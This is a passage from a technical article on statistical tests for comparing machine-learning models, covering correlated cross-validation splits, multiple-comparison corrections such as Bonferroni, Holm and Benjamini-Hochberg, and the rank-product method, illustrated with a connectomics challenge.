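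| Rounds of ten-fold cross-validation | Number of differences | True standard error, as a multiple of the one used | False positive rate at the 0.05 level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.5 | 15% |
| 10 | 100 | 3.5 | 57% |
| 30 | 300 | 5.9 | 74% |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 33 | 95% |

Simulations on real data give similar figures. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, drew samples of 100 to 2,000 cases from four large datasets: handwritten digits, brain scans, forest maps and metabolic networks. They made two copies of each sample and shuffled the labels of the same share of cases in both, choosing the cases independently for each copy. They then trained the same algorithm on both copies with identical splits and scored all the models against the original labels. Neither copy is better on average, so a sound test at the 0.05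 level should find a difference no more than 5 per cent of the time.

The 420 scenarios differed in dataset, sample size, amount of shuffling and method of tuning. With one round of ten-fold cross-validation, the paired t-test and the signed-rank test had an average false positive rate of about 19 per cent. With 30 rounds the average was 77 per cent, and the rate was clearly above 5 per cent in every scenario. It approached 100 per cent as the number of rounds grew. This happens because, as in the 50-patient example, one of two equally good algorithms will do slightly better by chance on any finite dataset, and with enough repeats the test detects that advantage.

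On the metabolic data, entering each case separately, instead of one average per fold, raised the false positive rate for a single round from 24 to 38 per cent. The cases in a fold share a trained model, so their results may be even more closely related than results from different folds.

Jafrasteh, Adeli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Variability in Comparing Accuracy of Neuroimaging Based Classification Models*, built their equally matched classifiers differently. On each split they trained one logistic regression, a standard linear classifier. They then made two models from it, one by adding a random vector to its coefficients and the other by subtracting the same vector. Neither model has an advantage by design. The researchers compared such pairs on three brain-imaging datasets:

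- ADNI, with 222 people with Alzheimer's disease and 222 healthy controls;
- ABIDE, with 300 people with autism and 300 controls in each comparison;
- ABCD, with 500 boys and 500 girls in each comparison, where the task was to identify the child's sex.

They repeated the comparison 100 times for each combination of folds and repeats. On ABCD, going from one repeat to ten raised the share of significant paired t-tests by 49 percentage points on average. Going from 2 folds to 50 raised it by 7 points. The pattern was similar with a neural network and with a simulated dataset of 10,000 cases.

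Not all of these significant results are strictly false positives, because the random vector stays the same throughout a comparison, and one of the two models may really be slightly more accurate with that vector. The rate of significant results is therefore hard to interpret. But its steep rise with the number of repeats is a clear warning, because extra repeats add no new people to the data.

Jafrasteh and colleagues also compared five ordinary classifiers using four significance tests and 25 combinations of folds and repeats, giving 100 results for each pair of classifiers. On ABCD, each of the ten pairs differed significantly in at least one of the 100 results, but no pair did so in all of them. A researcher could therefore try different settings until a favoured model won, and the reported cross-validation would look ordinary to readers.

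### How common the error is

Zeng and colleagues searched biomedical and general science journals with an impact factor of at least 15 for studies published between June 2020 and June 2025. They found 1,875 that compared the performance of models. More than half of these, 1,008, did not clearly report any test or confidence interval for the comparison. Further exclusions left 210 studies, and were mostly made because the procedure was unclear or did not use results from cross-validation folds.

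Of those 210 studies, 204 used a test that treats the results as independent, most often the paired t-test and next most often a Wilcoxon test. The proportion that did so did not vary detectably with the year, the scientific field, the impact factor, the journal's policies or the availability of data and code. Zeng and colleagues attribute the mistake to a gap in training rather than carelessness, and cite three of their own earlier papers that contain it.

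The figure of 97 per cent refers to tests rather than conclusions, since a large difference may remain significant under a valid test and the average scores are still valid estimates. The figure also covers only studies that explained their method well enough to check. Zeng and colleagues ask authors to state the number of folds and repeats, the exact test and the number of values used in it. If a paper mentions only a t-test after five-fold cross-validation with 100 repeats, readers can't tell whether the test used 100 values or 500.

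### Tests for finished models: McNemar and DeLong

For fixed models and a separate test set, the remedy is simple: use each case once. McNemar's test does this for accuracy. With many disagreements, analysts can replace the exact coin-toss calculation with an approximation, which Stata's *Approximate statistical tests for comparing binary classifier error rates using h2oml* (2025) gives as

χ² = (n₀₁ − n₁₀)² / (n₀₁ + n₁₀),

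where n₀₁ and n₁₀ are the numbers of cases that only one of the models gets right. For 7 and 5, χ² is 0.33 and the p-value is 0.56. The exact value of 0.77 is preferable with so few disagreements.

DeLong's test is the equivalent test for the AUC. It divides the difference between two AUCs by a standard error that accounts for each person appearing in many patient-control pairs and for both models scoring the same people. The challenge's organisers had a label and a probability from every system for every child, so they could have run both tests. Both assume that the children are independent of one another, which is far more plausible than assuming that overlapping subsets are independent.

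Researchers also use these tests after cross-validation. They pool the predictions from all the folds, so that each case has one prediction from a model that did not train on it, and treat them as the output of a single model. Jafrasteh and colleagues suggest consistently using McNemar's or DeLong's test here, because the results of these two tests varied less with the number of folds than those of the t-tests.

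Stable results can still be wrong. In the simulations by Zeng and colleagues, DeLong's test on pooled predictions had a false positive rate of 21 per cent on the forest data, compared with 13 per cent for the paired t-test. With 30 rounds, the rates were 77 and 72 per cent. The two groups' results probably differ because they built their pairs of models differently. Jafrasteh and colleagues derived both models from the same trained classifier, so chance variation in training largely cancels out. Zeng and colleagues trained the two models on differently corrupted labels, which creates variation that DeLong's test does not account for. Real algorithms also respond differently to the same training data, so the results of Zeng and colleagues are the better guide for comparing them.

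McNemar's test has the same limitation, since it does not measure how much the outcome depends on the training set. Dietterich still recommends it for algorithms that take too much computation to train more than once, because it was the only one of the five tests in that study with an acceptable false positive rate when each algorithm is trained only once.

### The corrected resampled t-test

Nadeau and Bengio's corrected resampled t-test restores the term that the paired t-test leaves out. It assumes that ρ equals the share of the data in each test set. The term ρ/(1 − ρ) then equals the number of test cases divided by the number of training cases, and the statistic is

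t = average difference / √(S² × (1/J + n_test/n_train)),

with J − 1 degrees of freedom.

Ten rounds of ten-fold cross-validation give J = 100 and n_test/n_train = 1/9. The factor in brackets is then 0.121 instead of 0.01, so the standard error is about 3.5 times larger. *Time for a change* applies the test to two probabilistic classifiers on one dataset. The average difference was 1.94 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.58. The corrected t is 3.52 in absolute value (p = 0.0007), compared with 12.3 without the correction. This difference remained significant, but an uncorrected t of 5 would have shrunk to 1.4.

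Under this test, further repeats help little after ten rounds of ten-fold cross-validation, because they can reduce the factor √(0.121) by at most about 4 per cent. The reduction is larger when an analyst starts with few splits. On a hepatitis dataset, *Time for a change* reports a p-value of 0.077 from 15 of the 100 differences and 0.048 from all of them. The tutorial describes this as the effect of adding data, but the other 85 differences come from the same dataset.

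The test's weakness is that it assumes a value of ρ that cannot be confirmed from a single dataset. It produces too many false positives if the true correlation is higher than assumed, and misses real differences if it is lower. Nadeau and Bengio devised the correction for independent random splits, and others later extended it to K-fold cross-validation. In the main simulations by Zeng and colleagues, the false positive rate was significantly above 5 per cent in 19 per cent of scenarios with repeated five-fold cross-validation and in 44 per cent with repeated ten-fold. The test controlled the rate in a second set of simulations with a different design. When its rate did exceed 5 per cent, the excess was small compared with that of the uncorrected test.

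Some researchers mistakenly average the ten differences within each round and apply the correction to the 30 averages instead of the 300 differences. The averages are much more strongly correlated than the single-fold differences, so the correction is too small and the false positive rate is high again.

The test also needs no extra training, because it uses the output of ordinary cross-validation. But it doesn't suit the challenge's subset scores, since the models were already finished and the ratio of test to training cases has no meaning there.

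Another shortcut, the "empirical test of differences", avoids estimating a standard error. It doubles the share of splits on which the overall leader is behind and uses the result as a p-value. Zeng and colleagues found that it controlled false positives after retraining but had very low power, so it often missed real differences. It is safe only when ρ is at most 0.5. In the 50-patient example, where the correlation between subsets is about 0.8, it would give a p-value of 0.13 instead of 0.77.

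### Five rounds of two-fold cross-validation

Dietterich's 5×2 test reduces the overlap between splits by changing the design. The analyst divides the data into two halves, trains both algorithms on one half and tests them on the other, then swaps the halves. This gives two differences, a and b, whose training sets have no cases in common. The analyst does this five times with new halves and estimates the variance in each round as (a − b)²/2. The test statistic is

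t = a₁ / √(average of the five variances),

with 5 degrees of freedom, where a₁ is the first difference from the first round. Dietterich recommends this test when it is practical to train each algorithm ten times, because it measures the variation due to the choice of training set.

The numerator of t uses only one of the ten differences, and which one comes first is arbitrary. Alpaydin (1999), in *Combined 5 X 2 Cv F Test*, noticed that the result could therefore depend on factors that should not affect it. In an invented example, five rounds give differences of 4 and 1, 2 and 3, 1 and 3, 3 and 2, and 2 and 4 percentage points, with an average variance of 1.9. With 4 in the numerator, t is 2.90, which is significant at the 0.05 level. If the analyst had swapped the labels on the two halves of the first round, the numerator would be 1 and t would be 0.73, which is not significant.

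Alpaydin's alternative uses all ten differences:

F = (sum of the ten squared differences) / (2 × sum of the five variances),

with 10 and 5 degrees of freedom. In the example F is 73/19 = 3.84, and significance requires 4.74. The order of the halves no longer matters. In Alpaydin's simulations, the F-test had both fewer false positives and more power than the original.

Jafrasteh and colleagues doubt that there is anything special about five rounds of two folds. Simulations by Zeng and colleagues partly support the choice, because both 5×2 tests reliably controlled false positives. But both had less power than the best alternative, and the t-test's confidence intervals were too wide. The models also train on only half of the data, so the tests compare how the algorithms perform when trained on that amount.

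### A Bayesian version with a zone of practical equivalence

All the tests so far check whether a difference is exactly zero, but a benchmark's users rarely want to know that. The Bayesian correlated t-test instead gives a probability distribution for the true average difference. With the uninformative prior that *Time for a change* uses, this distribution has the same centre and width as the one used in the corrected t-test. The analyst chooses a zone of practical equivalence, such as differences of less than 1 percentage point, and calculates three probabilities from the distribution: that A is better by more than this margin, that B is better by more than this margin, and that the two are practically equivalent.

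For two classifiers on one dataset, these probabilities were 0.13, 0.79 and 0.09. The difference would not be significant in an ordinary test, but the probabilities show that the second classifier is probably better by a useful margin, though the evidence is not strong. On the hepatitis dataset, the corrected t-test gave a p-value of 0.048, but nearly all of the probability lay inside the zone, so the difference was significant but too small to matter.

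*Time for a change* compared both methods using ten pairs of classifiers on each of 54 datasets, for 540 comparisons in total. It required a probability above 0.95 for a decision.

| Corrected t-test | Practically different | Practically equivalent | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant (199) | 142 | 6 | 51 |
| Not significant (341) | 0 | 74 | 267 |

The 74 decisions of equivalence are useful because a non-significant p-value cannot show that two classifiers are equivalent. An organiser could use such a decision to declare a tie.

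However, the method does not solve the problem of correlated splits. It uses the same assumed value of ρ as the corrected t-test, because ρ cannot be estimated from the data. Its maximum-likelihood estimate is zero whatever the results are. If the assumed ρ is too low, the distribution is too narrow and the three probabilities make the result look more certain than it is. The width of the zone is also a judgement. One percentage point is conventional for classification accuracy, but organisers should choose their own value before they see the scores.

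### SHARP: estimating the correlation instead of assuming it

Zeng and colleagues propose a test that avoids the assumption about ρ. They call it SHARP, for "split-half repeated", and it works as follows:

1. Divide the dataset at random into two halves, A and B.
2. Run K-fold cross-validation for both algorithms within A alone, and average the differences between them.
3. Do the same within B.
4. Repeat with new random halves, J times in all.

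The two averages from one repetition share no cases, so they are independent, while averages from different repetitions share cases and are correlated. Let s² now be the variance of one half's average, and ρ the correlation between averages from different repetitions. Both can be estimated, because half the squared difference between two averages has expected value s² if they come from the same repetition and s² × (1 − ρ) if they come from different ones. Ordinary cross-validation provides only the second kind of comparison. Fuchs and colleagues relied on a similar idea when they required enough data for two separate groups.

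The test statistic is the average of all 2J values divided by its standard error. The variance of that average is

s² × (1/(2J) + ((J − 1)/J) × ρ).

As J grows, the variance approaches s² × ρ instead of zero, so more repetitions cannot make an accidental difference significant. Zeng and colleagues estimate s² and ρ by fitting a normal distribution, assuming that the algorithms are equally good. This method controlled false positives best among the fitting methods they tried.

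SHARP's false positive rate was near or below 5 per cent in nearly all of the 420 scenarios. To measure power, Zeng and colleagues created a real difference by corrupting the labels in only one of the two copies. With five folds per half, SHARP detected this difference an average of 27.8 percentage points more often than the 5×2 t-test. Its advantage over the corrected t-test was small in the main simulations and disappeared in the second set. SHARP's 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true difference 96 per cent of the time. With five folds, the corrected t-test's intervals contained it 95 per cent of the time on average, but the rate varied much more between scenarios.

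With five folds inside each half, SHARP trains every model on only 40 per cent of the dataset. If one algorithm is better with few cases and the other with many, SHARP can favour the wrong one for someone who intends to train on the whole dataset. Zeng and colleagues could not have seen this problem in their simulations, because they always compared an algorithm with itself. The recommended 60 repetitions also require 600 training runs per algorithm, although each run uses a smaller training set than usual.

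For these reasons, Zeng and colleagues recommend SHARP as the default for a single dataset but consider the corrected t-test a reasonable choice when data are scarce. With 50 patients, each model would be trained on only 20 under SHARP, compared with 45 under the corrected test with ten-fold cross-validation. However, the corrected test relies on an assumption about ρ that nobody can check.

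## Correcting for hundreds of comparisons

Even a valid test at the 0.05 level gives a significant result one time in twenty when there is no real difference. The connectomics challenge needed 320 tests (10 × 16 × 2), so if all the systems were equally good, an average of 320 × 0.05 = 16 tests would be significant by chance.

The average is 16 whether or not the tests are related, but related tests tend to produce false positives together. For example, a false positive on sensitivity always comes with one on the false negative rate, because the two metrics are exact complements.

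### The Bonferroni correction

The Bonferroni correction limits the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of at least one false positive in a whole set of tests. It relies on the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. If an analyst runs m tests at the level α/m and every null hypothesis is true, then

Pr(at least one false positive) ≤ m × α/m = α.

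If some of the null hypotheses are false, fewer tests can produce a false positive and the sum is smaller.

The bound holds however the tests are related. When two false positives tend to occur together, adding their probabilities counts the overlap twice, so the sum is too high. When the tests are independent, Bonferroni is barely stricter than necessary. It gives a level of 0.05/320 = 0.000156, while the exact level for 320 independent tests, known as the Šidák correction, is 1 − 0.95^(1/320) = 0.000160. This contradicts an older claim, repeated by Demšar, that the correction is weak because it assumes independence. Bonferroni becomes too strict when the tests are closely related. If all 16 metrics always gave the same p-value, the true family-wise error rate would be at most 0.05/16, or about 0.003.

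Schirmer and colleagues' box plots mark p-values below 0.05, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 with one to four asterisks, so only four asterisks indicate significance at their rounded cut-off.

### What a strict level costs

With n differences, the signed-rank test's lowest possible p-value is 2/2ⁿ, which is 0.00024 for n = 13 and 0.00012 for n = 14. A comparison therefore needs at least 14 independent units to pass the level of 0.05/320, and with exactly 14, all the differences must have the same sign. The challenge's rounded level requires at least 15 units. With 20 units, a few differences can have the opposite sign, but the smaller rank sum can be only 12 at most, out of a total of 210, compared with 52 at the uncorrected level.

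The exact McNemar test has the same minimum p-value, where n is the number of cases that only one of the two systems gets right. The widest gap on accuracy, sensitivity or specificity in the challenge was probably ten children. In Task I, the medians suggest that S5 labelled about 16 of the 25 controls correctly and S1 about 6. At best, if S5 was right about every control that S1 got right, the p-value is 2/2¹⁰ = 0.002, more than ten times the corrected level. With the child as the unit, no pair of systems could have passed on any of these three metrics. Four asterisks are possible on these metrics only because the organisers tested 500 subset scores per system, which lowers the minimum p-value to about 10⁻¹⁵⁰.

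Larger benchmarks can detect differences between methods even at a strict significance level. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculates that a Bonferroni correction for 40 pairs multiplies the required sample size by 2.11. The same calculation at 80 per cent power multiplies it by about 2.7 for 320 tests. *Beyond IID* (2026) compares 27 methods for tabular data on 142 datasets, and 260 of the 351 pairs remain significantly different after correction.

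### Less wasteful corrections, on one list of p-values

In *An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets"*, García and Herrera (2008) compare several corrections on the same results. They tested five classifiers on 30 datasets: the decision tree C4.5, naive Bayes, the rule learner CN2, 1-NN (which copies the class of the most similar training case) and a method they call Kernel. Their p-values come from mean ranks, but the corrections work on any list of valid p-values. The table shows the level each p-value has to meet, with the Benjamini-Hochberg levels added.

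| Pair | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Shaffer | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4.5 and Kernel | 0.00000004 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| Naive Bayes and Kernel | 0.0000002 | 0.0050 | 0.0056 | 0.0083 | 0.010 |
| CN2 and Kernel | 0.0029 | 0.0050 | 0.0063 | 0.0083 | 0.015 |
| C4.5 and 1-NN | 0.0048 | 0.0050 | 0.0071 | 0.0083 | 0.020 |
| 1-NN and Kernel | 0.0080 | 0.0050 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
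| Naive Bayes and 1-NN | 0.0101 | 0.0050 | 0.0100 | 0.0125 | 0.030 |
| C4.5 and CN2 | 0.0128 | 0.0050 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| Naive Bayes and CN2 | 0.0247 | 0.0050 | 0.0167 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| 1-NN and CN2 | 0.744 | 0.0050 | 0.0250 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| C4.5 and naive Bayes | 0.807 | 0.0050 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |
| Significant pairs | | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |

**Holm's procedure** compares the smallest p-value with α/m, the next smallest with α/(m − 1), and so on, rejecting hypotheses until a p-value exceeds its level. In the table it stops at the sixth pair, where 0.0101 exceeds 0.0100. Despite the looser levels, the probability of rejecting any true null hypothesis is still at most α. Suppose that k of the null hypotheses are true. Until the procedure rejects one of them, it has rejected only false hypotheses, so at least k remain and the current level is at most α/k. Rejecting a true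 hypothesis therefore requires at least one of the k to have a p-value of α/k or less, and by the union bound the probability of that is at most α. Holm's procedure rejects everything that Bonferroni rejects, and sometimes more, under the same assumptions.

**Shaffer's procedure** adds a logical constraint. If C4.5 and Kernel differ, no other classifier can equal both of them. Once one pair differs, at most six of the ten null hypotheses can be true, which happens when four classifiers are equal and the fifth differs from them. The second level is therefore 0.05/6 instead of Holm's 0.05/9. The constraint helps much less with 320 tests because it only links pairs on the same metric and task. After the first rejection, up to 316 hypotheses could still be true, whereas Holm's procedure allows for 319.

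**The Bergmann-Hommel procedure** applies the same logic in full. It lists every way of dividing the classifiers into groups of equals, and keeps a null hypothesis only if some division that includes it is compatible with the p-values. This gives eight significant pairs. Computing time grows quickly, because the number of combinations to check rises from 51 for five classifiers to 21,146 for nine. García and Herrera recommend Shaffer's procedure for general use and Bergmann-Hommel when the differences are small.

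They also recommend reporting adjusted p-values, which readers can compare directly with 0.05. For the comparison between naive Bayes and 1-NN, the adjusted p-value is 0.101 with Bonferroni, 0.051 with Holm, 0.048 with Shaffer and 0.032 with Bergmann-Hommel.

### Controlling the share of false discoveries

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the significant results. The analyst finds the largest j for which the j-th smallest p-value is at most α × j/m, and declares the j results with the smallest p-values significant. In the example, this gives eight significant results, the same number as without correction.

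The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee covers independent tests and some forms of positive dependence. The Benjamini-Yekutieli version works under any dependence but divides every Benjamini-Hochberg level by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is about 6.3 for m = 320 tests. It would find six significant pairs here.

Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2025), in *Towards Reliable Testing for Multiple Information Retrieval System Comparisons*, recommend the signed-rank test with the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. In their simulations of search engines, this combination had the highest power of all the corrected tests. When all the systems were equal, it produced at least one false positive in about 5 per cent of experiments with 50 queries. But they simulated only cases where all the systems were equal or all were different, and they measured power on real data using only pairs that differed. When every difference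 is real, even a lenient procedure cannot produce a false positive. Most benchmarks probably mix real and absent differences, and in such cases controlling the false discovery rate permits more false positives than controlling the family-wise error rate.

Easy comparisons also loosen the Benjamini-Hochberg levels for the hard ones. *ProactBench* (2026), a benchmark of how language models anticipate users' needs, tested 36 correlations between benchmark scores. For one of its new scores, three of the six correlations with existing benchmarks were significant without correction. All three remained significant under Benjamini-Hochberg, but none did under Holm. At least 28 of the 36 correlations passed Benjamini-Hochberg, which put the level at 0.039 or higher, close to the uncorrected 0.05. Adding a very weak system to a competition would have a similar effect, because its clear defeats would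 make it easier for other pairs to pass.

Controlling the false discovery rate suits an exploratory table in which a few wrong entries do little harm. Controlling the family-wise error rate is better when awarding a prize or claiming that one system beats all its rivals, because a single false positive can make the whole conclusion wrong.

### Using the relationships between metrics

Resampling can estimate how closely the tests are related instead of preparing for the worst case. For the challenge, the Romano-Wolf procedure would work roughly as follows:

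1. Draw 50 children at random with replacement, keeping all five systems' answers for each child together.
2. Recalculate every metric and every pairwise difference, and subtract the difference observed in the original data.
3. Divide each result by its standard error and record the largest absolute value.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and use the value that only 5 per cent of the maxima exceed as the cut-off.
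5. Remove the pairs that pass, and repeat the procedure for the rest.

Adding duplicate metrics does not make this correction stricter. Sensitivity and the false negative rate give the same absolute value each time, so including both cannot raise the maximum. The Westfall-Young procedure is similar but shuffles the systems' answers within each child instead of drawing new samples.

These procedures do not always gain much power over Bonferroni. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated comparisons of 3 to 20 systems on a single metric. With continuous scores, the best system differed significantly from every other in 39.3 per cent of simulations with Bonferroni, 40.5 with Holm, 41.6 with Shaffer and 41.5 with Romano-Wolf. Arawjo recommends Romano-Wolf for 30 or more test items and Shaffer for fewer. With only ten items from real benchmarks,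 Romano-Wolf's family-wise error rate was 7.8 per cent. The gains in power should be larger with 16 overlapping metrics, which these simulations did not include.

Shuffling all the systems together can also greatly reduce a test's power to detect real differences. Otero and colleagues tested a method that compares each observed difference with the gap between the best and worst systems after shuffling. Its family-wise error rate was close to 5 per cent, but with ten or more pairs it almost never detected all the real differences. This is probably because shuffling mixes good systems with bad ones, so large differences between other systems raise the cut-off for a close pair.

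### Which tests form a family

All these corrections depend on which tests the analyst counts together. The challenge's organisers counted all 320 as one family, but there were other options:

| Family | Tests | Bonferroni level | Fewest units that can pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs, 16 metrics, two tasks | 320 | 0.00016 | 14 |
| All pairs, 16 metrics, one task | 160 | 0.00031 | 13 |
| All pairs, one metric, one task | 10 | 0.005 | 9 |
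| One system against four rivals, one metric, one task | 4 | 0.0125 | 8 |
| One planned comparison | 1 | 0.05 | 6 |

A family should contain every test that could have produced the claim. Someone who searches all 320 results for a significant difference has to correct for 320 tests. The challenge published a separate ranking for each task, so a family of 160 tests would have been defensible.

Planning fewer comparisons can change the result. In Demšar's example with four versions of C4.5, the largest gap in mean rank was 1.18, which fell short of the critical difference for comparing all six pairs. If the researcher had planned to compare only the three tuned versions with the original, the critical difference would have been 1.16, and the best version would have been significantly better than the original. Holm's procedure would have found two of the three significantly better.

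Tests must be chosen before seeing the scores, because the union bound covers only tests chosen in advance. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* declares its families before looking at the p-values, but one family compares neighbours in the ranking, which gives K − 1 tests for K systems. The scores determine which systems are neighbours, so dividing the significance level by K − 1 does not carry the usual guarantee. The same applies to a single test between the winner and the runner-up.

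Even when the tests are planned in advance, the corrected significance level depends on who enters. S3 and S4 came from the same team, and without S4 there would have been 192 tests and a significance level of 0.00026 for everyone else. Under Holm's procedure, the level for a pair is α divided by the number of pairs with equal or weaker evidence, so adding near-identical entries makes it harder for other pairs to pass. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues show that the difference between two time-series classifiers, DrCIF and InceptionTime, became significant when STSF replaced a third classifier, ResNet, in the comparison. They use uncorrected p-values, which avoid this problem and keep results comparable between papers, but an organiser awarding a prize still needs to guard against picking a winner that did best by luck among many comparisons.

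For a competition, the most practical solution is to name one primary metric per task in advance and report the others without significance tests. This leaves ten tests and avoids a stricter correction for metrics that mostly repeat each other, but one metric cannot represent every user's priorities. Organisers who want to test several can put them in a fixed order, test each at the full 0.05 level, and stop at the first non-significant result. For one pair of systems, the probability of any false positive is then at most 5 per cent, because one can occur only if the first true null hypothesis in the sequence is rejected.

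### Why corrections cannot repair invalid p-values

The union bound requires each p-value to be valid, meaning that a p-value of 0.00016 or less occurs at most 0.016 per cent of the time when there is no difference. Tests on repeated splits do not meet this condition. A correction does not solve the problem because it only lowers the cut-off, and more splits can push the p-value below any cut-off.

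In the earlier example of two models and 50 patients, 500 subsets gave a z of about 17, and z grows with the square root of the number of subsets. Bonferroni's correction for 320 tests raises the required z from 1.96 to 3.78, which takes about 25 subsets to reach. Correcting for a million tests would raise it to 5.45, which would take about 50.

Retraining on each split does not remove the problem. With ten rounds of ten-fold cross-validation and a correlation of 0.1 between the differences, as in the previous section, the ordinary paired t-test at the corrected level would have a false positive rate of about 26 per cent instead of 0.016 per cent. If there were no real differences, about 83 of 320 such tests would be significant on average.

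*Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* applies Holm's procedure to signed-rank tests on samples that overlap because they all come from the same pool of 500 instances. The paper acknowledges that the signed-rank test assumes independent samples, but Holm's procedure cannot correct for the dependence between them.

### How the tests may have created ties

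The pairwise tests may have decided which systems shared a place in the challenge's ranking. In Task I, systems tie exactly when their published medians are equal. In Task II, nine of the 16 ties are between systems with different medians, and four pairs with equal medians do not tie.

| Task II metric | Systems | Medians | Published places |
|---|---|---|---|
| False discovery rate | S2 and S5 | 0.48 and 0.47 | shared first |
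| Matthews correlation | S1 and S4 | −0.13 and −0.15 | shared last |
| Accuracy | S3 and S1 | 0.45 and 0.45 | third and fourth |
| False positive rate | S2 and S3 | 0.50 and 0.50 | second and third |

This pattern would make sense if systems tie when their difference is not significant, although Schirmer and colleagues do not state such a rule. The median false discovery rates of S2 and S5 probably come from 10 wrong labels out of 21 (0.476) and 9 out of 19 (0.474). A difference that small could easily be non-significant even with 500 scores. On accuracy, S1 and S3 may have had 22 and 23 right answers, and that difference of one child would be highly significant in a test on 500 subsets.

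The sorting software may have determined the order of the four untied pairs. S3 comes before S1 on accuracy and informedness, and before S2 on specificity, all metrics where higher is better. S2 comes before S3 on the false positive rate, where lower is better. A program would produce this order if it sorted equal medians by system number and reversed the list for metrics where higher is better. That would also explain why specificity and the false positive rate give different rankings.

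If the organisers did tie systems because their differences were not significant, the number of ties depends on how often they repeated the splits. More repeats would make more differences significant and break ties without any new data. A valid test at the same significance level would create more ties, with all five systems sharing first place on accuracy, sensitivity and specificity in both tasks. Ties also affect the combined rank because they change the ranks used in the rank product.

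### Why "not significant" does not mean "equal"

A test on a small sample can easily miss a real difference. Suppose that, across all children, system A is right and system B wrong for 25 per cent, and B is right and A wrong for 15 per cent, so that A's true accuracy is 10 points higher. With 50 children, McNemar's test would detect this difference about one time in five at the 0.05 level, and less than 1 per cent of the time at 0.05/320. Under the tie rule, these two systems would almost always share a place.

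When non-significant differences count as ties, the correction's stricter significance level reduces false claims of a difference but creates more false ties. These ties can also contradict each other, because two systems that each tie with a third may still differ significantly from one another.

To declare a tie, organisers need evidence of practical equivalence, such as a confidence interval that lies within a preset margin. Otero and colleagues found that five of their 595 pairs of search systems differed by no more than their chosen threshold over 687 queries, but they declined to call those pairs equal. The challenge had far less data. S2 and S5 share first place on accuracy in Task II, probably with 26 right answers each. If their errors were unrelated, exactly one of them would be right on about 24 of the 50 children, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in accuracy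 would run from about −19 to +19 percentage points.

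## The rank product

The last step of the challenge's procedure merged each system's 16 ranks into one number by multiplying them. If a system has ranks r₁, r₂, …, r_k on k metrics, its rank product is

RP = (r₁ × r₂ × … × r_k)^(1/k),

which is the geometric mean of the ranks. The best possible value is 1, for a system that comes first on every metric, and the worst is the number of systems. A system with ranks 1, 2 and 4 has a rank product of 8^(1/3) = 2, whereas its mean rank is 2.33.

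Taking logarithms shows what the multiplication does:

log RP = (log r₁ + log r₂ + … + log r_k) / k.

The rank product therefore orders systems by the average logarithm of their ranks. *An Analysis and Critique of the Scoring Method Used for Sport Climbing* (Stinson and Stinson, 2021) shows this for a competition with the same rule. In base-2 logarithms, ranks 1, 2 and 4 become 0, 1 and 2, so moving up from 2nd to 1st improves the average as much as moving up from 4th to 2nd. Dropping from 1st to 2nd worsens it about three times as much as dropping from 4th to 5th. With five systems and two metrics, a system ranked first and last (product 5) beats one ranked second and third (product 6), although the latter has the better mean rank, 2.5 against 3.

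### Origin in gene studies

*Rank products* (Breitling, Armengaud and colleagues, 2004) proposed the method for analysing microarrays, which measure the activity of thousands of genes at once. A typical experiment compares treated and untreated cells to find the genes whose activity changes. The measurements are noisy, and researchers can usually afford only a few repeats.

For each repeat, the researcher ranks all the genes by how much their activity rose, then calculates each gene's rank product over the repeats. Heskes, Eisinga and Breitling (2014) explain in *A fast algorithm for determining bounds and accurate approximate p-values* that a gene repeatedly near the top of the list is more likely to have truly changed. A single first place could easily be noise. The ranking also matters in practice because a laboratory can follow up only a limited number of candidates.

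Hong, Del Carratore and colleagues (2026), in *Bioconductor RankProd Package Vignette*, the guide to the method's standard software, list four assumptions:

- only a minority of the genes change in the direction of interest;
- the repeats are independent of one another;
- most of the changes are independent of one another;
- the measurements of all genes have about the same variance.

They consider the first three biologically reasonable. The fourth often fails, and researchers then transform the data to even out the variances before ranking.

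### The null distribution and its p-values

Under the null hypothesis, a gene is equally likely to take any of the n places in each list, independently of its place in the other lists. The probability that it comes first in all k lists is therefore 1/nᵏ. In one of Hong and colleagues' examples, with 500 genes and three repeats, one gene comes first in every repeat, so its rank product is 1 and its p-value is 1/500³, or 0.000000008.

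For other values, the p-value is the share of the nᵏ possible combinations of ranks whose product is no larger than the observed one. Let G_k(ρ) be the number of combinations of k ranks with a product of at most ρ. Fixing the rank in one list leaves a smaller problem of the same kind, so

G_k(ρ) = G_{k−1}(ρ/1) + G_{k−1}(ρ/2) + … + G_{k−1}(ρ/n).

For example, with five items and three lists, a rank product of 4 has a p-value of 0.10, because 13 of the 125 possible rank combinations have a product of 4 or less. If the first rank is 1, the other two can have a product of up to 4, which allows eight combinations. If the first rank is 2, the other two can have a product of up to 2, which allows three. First ranks of 3 and 4 allow one each, and 5 allows none.

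Exact counting becomes slow when the lists are long and the product is large. Researchers at first used permutation instead, shuffling every list at random many times and counting how often a gene got a rank product as small as the observed one. The number of shuffles must be well above 1/p, where p is the p-value, and Heskes and colleagues recommend about 100/p for accuracy. This makes permutation impractical for the very small p-values that matter when a study tests thousands of genes.

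Another shortcut treats the ranks as continuous. *Comparison and evaluation of methods for generating differentially expressed gene lists* describes a version of the rank product that divides each rank by the number of genes. The result behaves much like a p-value, since a gene in the top 1 per cent of a list gets at most 0.01. Multiplying such values is Fisher's method for combining independent tests, and it leads to a gamma distribution. But real ranks can't fall below 1, and the approximation is poor for the smallest products.

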